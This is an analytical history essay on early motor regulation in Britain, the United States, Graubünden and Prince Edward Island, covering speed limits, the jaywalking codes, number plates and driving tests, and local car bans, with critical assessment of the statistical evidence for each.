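The figures for pedestrians and cyclists come from a written answer in Hansard (1935), whose categories add up to slightly less than the published totals.

Road deaths fell by 8 per cent in the first year without a speed limit, but by 1934 they had passed the 1930 level, and critics blamed Morrison's reform. That explanation is less convincing because cyclists accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase between 1932 and 1934, when cycling was growing quickly, while pedestrian deaths rose by only 4 per cent. There were also more cars. About 32 people died for every 10,000 vehicles in 1930 and about 30 in 1934, so by that measure the roads were no deadlier without the limit.

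The experiment was also weaker than it looks, because most drivers had ignored the old limit and repealing it probably changed speeds very little. No one knew how fast cars were going when they killed people, either. In April 1930 an MP asked whether most victims had been hit by vehicles travelling below 20 miles an hour, and the Home Office minister could not answer (Hansard, 1930).

Oxford tried a city-wide limit of 30 mph in November 1933. Over five months the police prosecuted 164 people for speeding and also charged only two of them with reckless driving. Sir William Brass told the Commons that the police must therefore have thought the other 162 were driving safely. *To the Limit*, a history of speed limits on the website Roads.org.uk, quotes his speech. The figures also fit Willoughby de Broke's explanation that dangerous driving is hard to prove and police will charge whichever offence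 is easier to prove.

Oliver Stanley, the transport minister, made a better case for a speed limit in towns than the MPs of 1903 had. He described a child running off the pavement, an errand boy cycling with his arms folded and a pedestrian with an umbrella over her face. A driver at 20 or 30 miles an hour had a chance of saving them from their own mistakes, he argued, but a driver at 50 or 60 would kill them. The offence of dangerous driving did not deal well with such cases, because a skilful driver at 50 might have done nothing wrong before the child appeared.

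The Road Traffic Act of 1934 set a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas, which it defined by their street lighting. It also introduced a driving test and more pedestrian crossings. Leslie Hore-Belisha, who succeeded Stanley that year, marked the crossings with striped poles topped by orange globes, which people called Belisha beacons. Stewart reports in *What did motorists get upset about before lyrca-clad cyclists* that Hore-Belisha called the toll of 1934 "mass murder", while opponents of the limit defended an Englishman's freedom of the highway. Half of that year's casualties were pedestrians, and three-quarters of all casualties occurred in built-up areas.

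The speed limit began in March 1935. That year deaths fell by 11 per cent and injuries by about half as much, although the number of vehicles grew. In a broadcast reported in the Ashburton Guardian's *Roads Safer* (1936), Hore-Belisha called this conclusive proof of the wisdom of controlling speed. The figures are good evidence for the limit, because slower cars should reduce deaths more than injuries, and the driving test can explain little of the fall, since people who already drove did not have to take it. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the crossings arrived in the same towns at about the same time and nobody can separate the effects of the two. Deaths stayed between 6,500 and 6,700 a year until 1938.

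The pattern from 1930 to 1935 gives more support to a speed limit where pedestrians and vehicles mix than to a limit everywhere, roughly as the Commission had advised in 1906. The later rule was also better designed, because drivers could see where it applied and many thought 30 mph a reasonable speed in a town. Unlike the United States, Britain did not make it a general offence to cross the road away from a crossing.

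### American limits and village courts

American cities had speed limits for cars before most states did. In May 1899 a policeman on a bicycle arrested Jacob German for driving an electric taxi through Manhattan at 12 miles an hour when the limit was eight. Connecticut passed the first state speed law in 1901, with a limit of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 in the country. New York's law of 1904 allowed 10 in built-up districts, 15 in villages and 20 in open country. Unlike Britain's single limit of 20, New York's limits were at least lowest where most people walked.

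Local constables and part-time judges enforced the speed limits, and many of them earned a fee for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The motorists they stopped usually lived elsewhere and could not vote against them. A village on a main road could therefore raise money by fining outsiders, and motorists' clubs spent years publicising the worst speed traps.

The clearest account of how local officials and governments profited from fines comes from *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a Supreme Court case about alcohol. The mayor of North College Hill, a village outside Cincinnati, tried people for breaking the prohibition laws. In less than eight months of 1923 he made almost $700 in fees from convictions, on top of his salary, and the village kept a large share of the fines. The Court held that a judge with a direct financial interest in convicting could not give a defendant a fair trial.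 In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), it applied the same reasoning to traffic fines in an Ohio village that depended heavily on its mayor's court for revenue.

Fines of this kind are evidence of who gained from enforcement, but little evidence of why legislatures set the limits, since a village could profit from any rule that travellers often broke. The fines also gave motorists' organisations a real grievance, which helped them argue that speed laws had little to do with safety.

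### The Cincinnati ballot

In the early 1920s, American newspapers and city officials usually blamed motorists for street deaths. In 1922 Baltimore put up a monument to the 130 children killed in accidents there the previous year. The historian Peter Norton describes the mood in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the leading study of how American streets became places for cars. Parents, police chiefs, judges and safety campaigners still thought of a street as a place people could cross wherever they liked, and of a fast driver as an intruder.

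The most serious threat to the motor trade came from Cincinnati. In 1923 about 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to carry a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. British police had struggled for twenty years to prove that drivers were speeding. Governors would have solved that problem, because nobody would have needed to catch or time a speeding car.

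Car dealers, motorists' clubs and the industry's national organisations campaigned together against the proposal before the November election. They wrote to every car owner in the city, warning that the measure would make the city as backward as they believed China was. On polling day, young women asked men to vote no. The proposal lost by a wide margin.

The campaign against the governor had a commercial motive, since buyers paid for speed and a car that could not exceed 25 miles an hour would have been harder to sell. It also had honest arguments available. The governor would have stayed on the engine outside the city, where 25 was slower than many drivers thought reasonable. Owners could have tampered with it, and a car travelling at 25 could still kill a child. The size of the defeat shows that many people who were not dealers disliked the idea, but not how many had made up their minds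 before the campaign.

Norton sees the vote as a turning point because scattered dealers, clubs and manufacturers learned from it to act together. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the manufacturers' trade body, set up a free service for newspapers. Reporters sent in the bare facts of an accident and received a finished article that often blamed the pedestrian. Motorists' clubs also paid for school safety lessons that taught children the street was for cars.

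### Jaywalking and the model ordinance

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone too ignorant to walk properly in a city. The word appeared in newspapers by about 1905, before the motor industry was well organised, and Kansas City had a rule against jaywalking by 1912. Norton argues that the insult was unpopular at first and that motorists' groups later made it respectable. In their safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and organisers held mock trials in the street.

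Los Angeles turned the campaign into law. Its traffic commission, led by Paul Hoffman, a Studebaker dealer, hired a young researcher, Miller McClintock, to draft a new code, which took effect in January 1925. The code required pedestrians to use marked crossings in the business district and obey traffic signals. The Automobile Club of Southern California helped publicise the rules and advised policemen to rely on ridicule, blowing a whistle at offenders so that other pedestrians would stare. McClintock later ran a traffic research bureau that Studebaker funded.

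Meanwhile Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, had called a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which first met in December 1924. States had different rules on speed, signals and right of way, and drivers who crossed state lines could not be expected to know them all. The second meeting, in March 1926, approved a Uniform Vehicle Code for states to adopt. A Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance for cities followed in 1928. Neither had legal force until a legislature or city council passed it, but many legislatures and councils did, which spread the same basic rules across the country.

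The code set a limit of 35 miles an hour on the open road and lower limits in towns and near schools. These limits were prima facie, meaning that a driver who exceeded one was presumed to be going too fast but could try to prove in court that the speed had been safe. Keeping within the limit was no defence if conditions made the speed dangerous. The scheme addressed both of the fears that MPs had raised in August 1903.

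The code required drivers in business and residential districts to give way to pedestrians at marked crossings and at corners, unless a policeman or signal was directing traffic. Pedestrians who crossed elsewhere had to give way to vehicles. In most states, breaking this rule could also prevent an injured pedestrian from recovering damages, because it was strong evidence of carelessness, and people whose own carelessness had contributed to their injuries could recover nothing.

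The motor industry was heavily involved in all this. According to Norton, the conference relied heavily on the industry's money and people, the Detroit car man William Metzger chaired the committee on the city ordinance, and the ordinance's text followed the Los Angeles code. Yet railways, streetcar companies, insurers and the National Safety Council also supported the conference. Streetcar companies had their own reasons to want orderly crossings, and insurers paid less when fewer people were hurt. School safety campaigners and car makers, the Baptists and bootleggers in Yandle's terms, could agree that children should cross at corners.

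Norton's account leaves room for disagreement about how much the industry caused. Some cities already had rules for pedestrians before the campaigns of the 1920s, and police and traffic reformers had their own reasons for wanting order. Clay McShane's *Down the Asphalt Path* (1994) puts more weight on the late nineteenth century, when cities began paving streets and came to value them as routes rather than as places to meet and play. Car ownership also grew from one vehicle for every 77 Americans in 1913 to one for every five in 1926. By then, councils could please a large part of their electorate by favouring drivers, whether or not the industry lobbied them.

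These points weaken the popular claim that car makers invented jaywalking, which Norton does not make. They weaken his main argument less, because the industry's campaign explains the form the rules took. Growing car ownership might have led any city to regulate crossings, but it does not explain why organised motorists fought a device that would have slowed cars while paying to promote duties for pedestrians. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is unusually good for this period, but it is harder to show that the public was worse off, because crossing at a corner is probably safer than stepping out between parked cars.

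The accident figures do not show whether the new codes made pedestrians safer. American deaths per mile hardly changed between 1926 and 1935, while cities were adopting the codes, so the codes brought no obvious improvement in that period. A fair test would require knowing how many people walked and how far, which nobody recorded. Even a fall in pedestrian deaths could mean either that crossings had become safer or that fewer people were willing to cross. Parents who kept their children off the street, for example, would have reduced deaths without making the street safer.

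## Number plates and driving licences

A speed limit is hard to enforce against a driver nobody can identify. Governments dealt with this through three measures that people often treat as one. Registration links a car to its owner and gives it a visible mark. A driving licence links a person to a record that a court can add to or cancel. A driving test checks whether someone can handle a car and knows the rules before driving alone.

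| Measure | Harm it can reduce | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and number plate | Drivers who injure someone and drive off | Anyone who has borrowed or stolen the car |
| Licence without a test | Repeated bad driving, once a court suspends the licence | Beginners who cannot drive |
| Driving test | Accidents that come from incompetence or ignorance of the rules | Skilled drivers who take risks |

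Even with number plates, police could often trace a car's owner but not its driver, which is why they wanted drivers to have licences too. In January 1914 a man in Los Angeles drove into an excavation and abandoned his injured companion. Detectives found the most recent owner of the second-hand car, but his registration number did not match the one on the car.

### The five-shilling licence

From 1 January 1904 every British car had to carry a number from a county or county borough council, and every driver needed a licence. Under the Act that the UK Parliament had passed the previous August, registering a car cost £1 and a licence cost five shillings a year. Councils had to grant a licence to any resident who paid, even one with no driving experience, unless the applicant was under 17 or a court had disqualified him. The British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and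 the driving test* describes the licences as purely a means of identifying vehicles and their drivers.

The Act was well designed for identifying drivers. An owner had to help the police find out who had been driving. After an accident "owing to the presence of the motor car on the road", the driver had to stop and, if asked, give his name. This applied even when a horse bolted at the sight of a car that had not touched it. Courts wrote convictions on the licence and sent the council a copy, and a driver who concealed a conviction when applying for another licence committed an offence. The main weakness was that each council kept its own records, which Britain began to centralise only in the 1960s.

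Many motorists disliked the plates. Cabs carried numbers and private carriages did not, so a plate seemed to put a gentleman's car in the same class as a vehicle for hire. A better objection was that the rule was unfair, since a reckless man with a horse and trap could still drive off unidentified. A witness might also misread a number and send the police to an innocent owner. Dust made this more likely, and the Act excused a driver whose plate was unreadable if he could prove he had taken reasonable steps to keep it clean. Motorists also had a political grievance, because they got the plates without the promised end to the general speed limit.

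The Automobile Club nevertheless backed licences as a means of identification, according to Veteran Car Run's *An Interesting Read* (2019), and believed that responsible driving was the best way to change public opinion of the car. In April 1905 it opened its own driving test to all motorists, but the test was voluntary, so the drivers who most needed it could ignore it. Candidates had to manoeuvre a car, drive it in heavy traffic, and answer questions on road signs and the law. Paid drivers took a longer section on mechanics as well, and those who passed could join a register that club members used to find chauffeurs.

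The usual argument against a compulsory test was that it could show whether a candidate was able to drive carefully, but not whether he would do so once he was alone. American magistrates said much the same. In 1932 the Los Angeles judge Paonessa estimated that drivers with many years behind the wheel accounted for nine out of ten of the reckless driving cases he saw. Testing everyone would also need a staff of examiners. As late as 1930 British regulations reserved tests for disabled drivers, while other applicants had only to declare that they were fit. Over the next four years officials gained the power to test bus and lorry drivers.

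Compulsory tests for new drivers began on 1 June 1935. They cost 7s 6d and lasted half an hour, and because there were no test centres, the 250 examiners met candidates at railway stations and in car parks. About 246,000 people applied that year and 63 per cent passed. Only people who had started driving since 1 April 1934 had to take the test, so most voters who already drove were exempt, however badly they drove.

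### Initials, numbers and chauffeurs' badges

New York became the first American state to require registration in 1901. The owner had to display his initials on the car, and The Henry Ford's *New York License Plate, 1901* explains that he could make the plate himself or buy a kit. According to Time, 715 owners had applied by September. By the following April there were 1,566 registrations. So many owners shared the same initials that the marks could not identify anyone, so in May 1903 the state switched to numbers. Massachusetts began issuing official plates the same year, while New Yorkers kept supplying their own until 1910.

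States were slower to license drivers, and several started with professional drivers. Early cars were hard to drive and repair, so wealthy owners hired chauffeurs, and by 1911 the country had about 100,000 of them for 450,000 cars. According to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America's Early Automobile Era*, employers complained of a "chauffeur problem" between 1903 and 1912, and newspapers ran stories of chauffeurs taking their employers' cars for joyrides. A licence could therefore help employers control their chauffeurs as well as help the police trace drivers.

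California's law of 1905 shows how much the distinction between owner and chauffeur mattered to motorists. The state's Automobile Club had asked for the law, which required owners to register their cars and chauffeurs to pay $2, register their names and wear a badge. The Secretary of State, Charles Curry, decided that an owner who drove his own car was also a chauffeur. Furious club members sent representatives to Sacramento, and Curry gave way within days.

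It was reasonable to start with paid drivers. They drove more than most owners did, they carried people who had to trust them, and states already licensed trades such as plumbing and medicine. A California court used this reasoning in 1914, when Charles Stork, an unlicensed chauffeur, argued that exempting owners was arbitrary. Justice Henshaw replied that chauffeurs offered their services to the public, which was entitled to protection. But owners were as dangerous to pedestrians as chauffeurs were, and a law that exempted them identified too few drivers. Paying a fee and wearing a badge also did not make anyone a better driver.

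### The slow spread of examinations

The Federal Highway Administration's table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) gives the year of each state's first licence law and first examination. The following totals cover the 48 contiguous states.

| By the end of | States with a licence law | States with an examination |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 14 | 6 |
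| 1930 | 22 | 13 |
| 1935 | 35 | 20 |
| 1940 | 44 | 33 |

Thirty-five of the 48 states still let people drive without an examination in 1930. Missouri was one of the first two states to license drivers, in 1903, but did not examine them until 1952. South Dakota was the last state to require a licence, in 1954, and the last to require an examination, in 1959.

The totals leave out laws that covered only chauffeurs. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 and all other drivers from 1920. New York began licensing chauffeurs in 1910, all drivers in New York City in 1917 and drivers in the rest of the state in 1924. The Spectator's *How America Is Dealing with the Careless Driver* (1925) counted 18 states that licensed all drivers and 14 with no licence law of any kind. The other 16 presumably licensed only some drivers, mostly chauffeurs.

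A licensing law could also have little effect for years. California's Act of 1913 required ordinary drivers to have licences, but officials did not enforce it, and the state had to start again in 1917. In 1935 its motor department estimated that 350,000 people were driving with no licence or an expired one. The state's examinations, which began in the mid-1920s, were often brief. An examiner could skip the road test if the written answers were good, and the examination then took about fifteen minutes. The Automobile Club of Southern California could issue licences to its own members.

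Part of the delay was probably political. Examinations were a nuisance for every family with a car, which by the 1920s meant a large share of the electorate, while speed limits affected drivers only when they broke them. Some motorists also saw licensing as a tax. In 1909 a contributor to a Los Angeles newspaper dismissed Connecticut's and New Jersey's licences as a way to extract money from drivers, and called for French-style tests of competence instead. Twenty years later, when California had both licences and examinations, a reader complained that the examinations wasted motorists' money and that only people with a record of violations should have to take them.

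### Who asked for licences

Police chiefs wanted driving licences to prevent accidents. In one month of 1912, drivers in Los Angeles failed to report more than thirty accidents. The city's police chief wanted a licence that the state could revoke, which he thought would prevent more accidents than the state's speed limits did. Farmers pressed for general controls on motorists, because cars frightened their animals and could be miles away before anyone caught them. Number plates at least let farmers identify the cars they reported.

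Governments also gained revenue. California put its 1905 fees into general funds, but from 1913 the money went to roads, which motorists preferred. Ordinary drivers there paid nothing for a licence until 1947, partly because motoring clubs fought the charge. The clubs supported stricter licensing but strongly opposed a 1931 proposal for a $1 fee every two years. The search for revenue explains registration much better than it explains driving tests, which cost money to run.

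Motor clubs and the car trade also had reason to support licences because a driver who crossed a state line could meet different requirements. In 1911 a congressman from Pennsylvania proposed a federal licence that would have exempted travellers from the licensing requirements of the states they passed through, but the bill failed. The motor clubs later lobbied legislatures to adopt the model licensing law in the Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926.

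Licences also suited the industry because they put the blame for accidents on a minority of drivers. Alternatives proposed in the 1920s included speed governors on every car and the seizure of reckless drivers' vehicles, either of which would have made cars harder to sell. Licensing let nearly everyone keep driving while the state removed the worst drivers. In Yandle's terms, the police were the Baptists of this campaign and the car trade its bootleggers, though both wanted the same law and their alliance did not obviously make its terms worse. Licensing did more harm by displacing efforts to make vehicles safer. The National Safety Council, which grew out of a movement of employers and insurers to prevent factory accidents, told the public in 1933 that further improvements to vehicles could prevent only 5 or 10 per cent of accidents. Seat belts and stronger car bodies later saved enough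 lives to make that figure look much too low.

### Whether licences saved lives

The fullest early comparison came from the same council. In *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers*, an article of February 1933, Baker compared the growth of road deaths between 1916 and 1931 in states that had a licence law with an examination and a strong central authority to run it, and in states that had no such law. Baker reported that deaths in the licensing states were 31 per cent lower than they would have been if they had grown as fast as in the other states. The gap had widened from 20 per cent in 1926 to 29 per cent in 1929.

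This was a sensible design for its day because it compared each group with its own past instead of only comparing safety between states. Its weakness is that the states were changing in other ways. All six that examined ordinary drivers by 1920 were on the Atlantic side of the country between New Hampshire and Maryland, where cars had arrived early. Deaths would have grown faster in places that were still acquiring their first cars, with or without a licence law, and Baker gave no rate per vehicle or per mile. He pointed out that petrol use rose faster in urban states than in rural ones in 1931, which should have made the licensing states' results look worse. But the difference in his most recent figures is small. From 1929 to 1931, deaths rose by 6.5 per cent in twelve licensing states and by 7.3 per cent in the country as a whole.

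Other figures in circulation were worse. *The Proof of the Pudding*, a newspaper item based on the council's statistics for 1930, set ten states with strong laws against 24 without examinations and claimed that an examination in every state would have saved 1,700 lives that year. That is about one death in eighteen, a modest claim, but it rested on a change over a single year, and the ten states included Rhode Island, where the toll was small enough to swing by chance. Campaigners also published growth rates for 1921 to 1930:

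| Type of state | Growth in deaths | Growth in registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with an examination | 127% | 223% |
| Licence for a fee only | 224% | 175% |
| No licence | 347% | 242% |

These numbers cannot all be right. The three groups together cover every state, so they cannot all have grown faster than national registrations, which rose by only about 155 per cent over those years.

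Nobody could tell, either, which part of a licensing system was responsible for any benefit. Baker thought that handing out licences would not make drivers cautious "any more than waving a flag will make them patriotic". He attributed much of the benefit to suspensions, and Massachusetts by then suspended or revoked a licence for every serious accident, though not always the licence of the driver involved. In the year to December 1923 it revoked 11,613 licences, 3,335 of them for drunk driving. Taking drunk drivers off the road may well save lives, but a state with licences and courts can do that without a driving test.

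Psychologists hoped to do better by identifying dangerous drivers in advance. In the 1920s a Chicago consultant tested taxi drivers with an electrical device that simulated a sudden emergency and timed how quickly they reached for the brake, which delighted the president of the cab company. In 1939 researchers compared the results of such tests with the records of Connecticut drivers and found that the tests predicted accidents very poorly.

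The British evidence is a single before-and-after comparison. *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* (Press and Journal, 2015) repeats the popular claim that deaths fell by 1,000 within a year of the test's introduction. The annual total fell by about 840 between 1934 and 1935, and the 30 mph limit had begun about eleven weeks before the test became compulsory. Some 155,000 people passed in 1935, about one for every fifteen vehicles in use, so the test cannot have changed how people drove much by December. Any benefit would have built up slowly as tested drivers replaced untested ones, and by then too much else had changed to measure it.

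The evidence that examinations saved lives is therefore thin. They plausibly did some good, because a beginner who has had to practise is probably safer than one who has not. The case for number plates also rests on common sense, but it is stronger, because a driver who expects the police to trace him has a reason to stop.

### Who was kept off the road

In 1902 the established drivers of horse-drawn carriages in Pasadena, California, proposed a $50-a-year licence to shut out men who worked only in the tourist season. Motor licences cost far less, at five shillings or $2. That was trivial beside the price of a car, and railways and stable owners gained little from it. Cities later used more expensive permits against jitneys, but those were licences to carry passengers for money.

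Examinations turned away more people, though mostly for a short time. Massachusetts rejected 21 per cent of applicants in 1923, and Washington, D.C., rejected 26 per cent. By Baker's account, Massachusetts eventually refused 3 per cent or fewer. People who were already driving when Britain introduced its test gained the lasting advantage, since they never had to pass it. But this group included everyone with a licence, and they had no rivals to exclude.

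A few groups did face real barriers. Black chauffeurs formed clubs in many American cities that worked like small unions, and in Miami their right to drive at all was in dispute, more because of white hostility than any test of skill. Deaf people faced formal bans. In the 1920s at least four states refused to license them and others were considering it, according to Gallaudet University's *The Right to Drive*. Legislators had assumed that a person who could not hear a horn could not drive safely, a reasonable guess that was easy to check. The National Association of the Deaf set up an Automobile Bureau to collect statistics on deaf drivers, and the states dropped the bans as the drivers' good safety record became known.

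## Places that banned cars

Two places kept almost everyone from driving. Graubünden, a mountainous canton in eastern Switzerland, closed its roads to cars in 1900 and did not open them for good until 1925. Prince Edward Island, a farming province off the east coast of Canada, banned cars in 1908 and let them back in stages over the next decade. People in both places voted directly on whether to allow cars, while Britain had held no such vote on the flag law or the speed limits.

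### Graubünden, 1900 to 1925

The ban began as an order issued by the canton's government on 17 August 1900. Cars had endangered mail coaches and other traffic, and the government feared a catastrophe if this went on. A judgment of the Swiss Federal Court, *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), describes the order and much of what followed.

Cars were a real danger on Graubünden's mountain roads. *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (Steiner, 2025) describes carriage drivers' fear that a car coming round a bend would make their horses bolt and drag the passengers down the mountain. Cars also threw up clouds of dust from the gravel and crushed-stone roads.

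Money was also a reason for the ban. According to Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, the communes maintained most of a very long road network, often with unpaid labour, so villagers could end up repairing roads that rich tourists from the lowlands had torn up. Hardly any locals were worse off under the ban. Gaudenz Issler, a Davos politician, had bought the canton's first car in 1897 but soon returned it because the roads did not suit it.

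The canton's parliament tried several times to relax the ban, but the voters had the last word.

| Date | Question put to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 1907 | Open certain roads to cars for a 50-franc fee | Rejected |
| 5 March 1911 | Ban all cars by law and stop the government granting permits | Accepted |
| 21 March 1920 | Admit cars for listed purposes on roads the government chose | Rejected, 14,644 to 6,754 |
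| 24 June 1923 | Open some roads on trial until the end of 1924 | Accepted |
| 18 January 1925 | Go on admitting cars after the trial | Rejected |
| 21 June 1925 | Lift the ban | Accepted, with 52 per cent |

Accounts differ on the number of votes. Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils*, a report on a 2025 exhibition, gives seven, Landwehr gives nine and Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* gives ten. Swissinfo also reports that voters refused any relaxation nine times before 1925, which cannot be right if they accepted the trial opening of 1923.

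The ban also had exceptions that the canton did not choose. From 1909, federal rules exempted army vehicles. In 1918, when food and fuel were short, the federal government let the canton issue permits for essential supplies and later for medical transport, and 22 vehicles received permits. The federal post office ran its first motor bus in the canton in June 1919, between Reichenau and Flims, and cut the journey by nearly three hours. By the summer of 1920, post buses with 18 to 20 seats were using several main roads while much smaller private cars were still banned, a difference that had more to do with the limits of the canton's power than with its view of the danger.

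Everyone else had to use horses. The German mouthwash manufacturer Karl August Lingner owned a castle in the Lower Engadine and could start his engine only on his own land. An Italian count who owned marble quarries could drive as far as the border village of Castasegna, where horses took over, according to Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018).

### What the votes prove

Graubünden's votes reversed Stigler's pattern, in which a few firms with much at stake prevail over the public. The majority suffered the dust and paid for the roads, while many who wanted to drive lived elsewhere and could not vote. The 68 per cent who voted no in March 1920 must have included a great many people besides coachmen and railway staff.

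Even a large majority can have interests of its own. Farmers who kept horses and helped to mend the road gained from the ban as surely as coach owners did. Only men could vote. Opponents of the car appealed to resentment as much as to safety, and one of their posters asked whether the people of Graubünden wanted to slave for motorists who roared past them in contempt.

Voters in 1920 knew more about cars than those in 1907. Army lorries had used the canton's roads every day during the war, and a motoring journalist reported at the time that they had run without trouble and that the old fear had gone. Yet two-thirds of voters then refused to open the roads to cars even to a limited extent. Either the journalist misjudged the public mood or accidents were no longer the main objection.

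The timing of the votes may also have affected the result. Critics of the 1925 decision said that many farmers were in the mountain pastures with their cattle in June and could not vote. If turnout matched that of March 1920, the 52 per cent majority was a lead of about 850 votes, which absent farmers could easily have overturned. Both votes that opened roads to ordinary cars took place in late June, and the January vote between them went the other way. But opinion was also changing. In May 1927, 53.2 per cent of Graubünden's voters supported a federal law on motor traffic that the country as a whole rejected, according to Bundesamt für Statistik's *Automobil- und Fahrradverkehr*, although voters could support regulating cars without supporting cars themselves.

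A group of residents led by L. Kofmel of Chur, the cantonal capital, challenged the ban in the Federal Court in 1920. They argued that army vehicles, post buses and the experience of other mountain cantons had shown that Alpine roads could take cars, and that speed limits and Sunday restrictions would deal with any remaining nuisance. The judges dismissed the case. They asked only whether the canton had serious public reasons for the ban, rather than a whim or a dislike of novelty, and they accepted dust, fumes and danger to other road users as serious reasons. They added that these harms were worse in the mountains, and worse as long as motorists faced no stricter liability for accidents. Because the judges left it to the canton to weigh the harms against the benefits, the judgment is good evidence that the ban had a genuine purpose, but it provides no evidence that a milder rule would have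 failed.

The neighbouring canton of Uri barred cars from its Alpine roads in 1901, then adopted a milder rule in 1906, opening the Gotthard pass to them for a few hours a day. It removed that limit in 1917. The fixed hours kept cars and horses apart, as Britain's night orders had done with traction engines, while still letting people drive.

### The railway, the carters and the hotels

The canton of Graubünden had a large investment to protect when its government banned cars. It had been the majority shareholder of the Rhaetian Railway since 1896, according to *Verkehrsverbindungen*, a chapter of an atlas of the canton, and the railway was then building its expensive Albula line. The popular claim that railways were behind the British flag law rests on much thinner evidence.

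The canton's government largely owned the railway, but it was not the main force behind the ban. It tried to open roads to cars in 1906, 1910 and 1920, and voters blocked it or forced it to retreat each time. The few tourists' cars of 1900 also did not threaten the railway's freight business. Because of the canton's stake, taxpayers would have borne the railway's losses, so voters who wanted to protect it were protecting their own money.

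The railway's influence is much clearer in the rules that followed the ban. After 1925 the canton still barred vans and lorries from valleys with a train service, and Steiner, drawing on the historian Simon Bundi, attributes this to the railway's fear of competition for goods. A rule meant to limit road wear would have barred lorries from the weakest roads, whether or not the valley had a train. Private coaches with more than eight seats also remained illegal until 1927, although the much larger post buses had been running for years.

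The pattern continued after a federal traffic law of 1932 required the canton to revise its rules. According to the motoring press, the government first planned to fully open a few through routes, but the Rhaetian Railway objected, and the next draft left no main road on which a lorry could cross the whole canton. Peltzman's advice to separate a rule's origin from its later operation applies here. Frightened horses and the cost of roads explain the ban of 1900, while the details of the lorry rules show the influence of a railway protecting its business.

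Carters and coachmen had the most to lose, and Swissinfo reports that they feared for their livelihoods. After the ban ended, some gave up their horses and began carrying goods and passengers by motor vehicle.

Many resorts at first supported the ban because they thought that guests from Hamburg, Berlin or London came for quiet and clean air. The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen, who spent his summers in Pontresina, preferred a private carriage even after the railway arrived. As more rich visitors bought cars, hoteliers began to fear losing them and turned against the ban. The hotels wanted to please their guests throughout, so a commercial interest does not always predict which side of a rule a business will take.

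### After the ban

Cars became legal on 22 June 1925, with speed limits of 12 kilometres an hour in villages and 40 outside them. Some opponents scattered nails on the roads. Only 136 passenger cars were registered in the canton at the end of that year. By 1929 there were about 700, and according to Swissinfo, the total number of vehicles grew tenfold within six years. Most car owners were still well off, and a 1932 register lists company directors, lawyers and the self-employed.

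Histories of the ban include figures for cars but not for casualties, and there were so few cars that one bad crash could have changed the accident rate dramatically. The ban must have prevented some deaths, but it also slowed doctors travelling to patients in remote valleys, and doctors were among those who campaigned for cars.

Voters had been right to worry about the cost of roads. The canton lobbied hard for federal money, and in 1934 the federal government agreed to expand the mountain road network and pay a large share of the cost. Taxpayers elsewhere in Switzerland therefore paid most of the cost of the roads that the communes had feared paying for. Also in 1934, the canton began clearing the Julier Pass for winter traffic.

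*Verkehrsverbindungen* dates the railway's crisis from the First World War, when cars were still illegal, to the 1940s, with signs of recovery in the late 1920s, just after the roads opened to cars. The railway survived on public money. Banning cars had not kept it profitable, but the figures cannot show whether the lorry ban was worthwhile, because freight might have shrunk faster if lorries had been free to compete.

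### Prince Edward Island and Bermuda

Prince Edward Island had seven private cars when its legislature banned them in March 1908. By one local account, the province had already kept cars off country roads and charged owners $500 a year to drive in the city on non-market days. That charge, much like the tolls on Gurney's steam carriages, looks designed to keep the vehicles off the road. The 1908 law covered every vehicle with an engine except trains and steam road rollers, and offenders risked a $500 fine, six months in jail, or both.

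Islanders complained that cars frightened horses, raised dust and made people afraid to go to market or to church. Legislators of both parties agreed. *The Machine in the Garden* (Mullally, 2003) describes a nearly unanimous vote in which the opposition criticised the Liberal government only for not going far enough. It also quotes the common view of motoring as "a fad of millionaires and fools". The Lake Wakatip Mail (1911), a New Zealand newspaper, printed a report from the American consulate that the legislature had unanimously refused to repeal the law.

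Some later historians treated Prince Edward Island's ban as absurd, but Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asked whether it was a logical response to local conditions. For most islanders in 1908 it probably was, since almost everyone travelled by horse and the ban stopped only seven car owners from driving. The pressure for the ban came from farmers, and the province had no stake in the island's railway, which the federal government owned. The island banned cars without that incentive, so Graubünden might well have done the same without its railway shares.

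By 1913 the balance of interests had changed. Some islanders had grown rich breeding silver foxes for their fur, and one breeder, William Keir Rogers, campaigned for cars and better roads. Businessmen in the two main towns claimed that the ban was costing $90,000 in lost tourism, an estimate they had reason to inflate. In April the government allowed cars on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. It kept the ban on the other four days because horses gathered then for markets, shopping and church, according to *A History of Elmsdale, Elmsdale West, and Brockton, Prince Edward Island* (2023). This rule fitted the danger to horses far better than the total ban had, but farmers were furious that the government had consulted businessmen and not them, and one minister, Murdock Kennedy, resigned.

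The government then put the question to meetings in every school district. Newspapers estimated that more than 90 per cent of those who took part wanted the full ban back, but the government suppressed the official results, so the estimate can't be checked. It let districts decide instead, and a road could open if three-quarters of the residents signed a petition. This gave a say to the people who lived with the dust, but it made it hard to travel by car between districts. In June 1917 the road from Alberton to Elmsdale opened while the one from Elmsdale to Profit's Corner stayed shut. Frank Tuplin, a fox breeder whose town still banned cars, sent his car to Charlottetown by train whenever he wanted to drive there.

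In 1917 Prince Edward Island's legislature split 14 to 14 on a bill to open the whole province to cars, and the Speaker's vote carried it. Cars could use every road on every day by 1918 or 1919, depending on the account. The new rules also helped the tourist trade, since visitors paid no annual motor tax unless they drove on the island for more than four weeks a year, according to an official yearbook held by Statistics Canada. Farmers blocked some roads for a few years afterwards, but by 1928 the village of Mount Stewart had ten filling stations on its main street.

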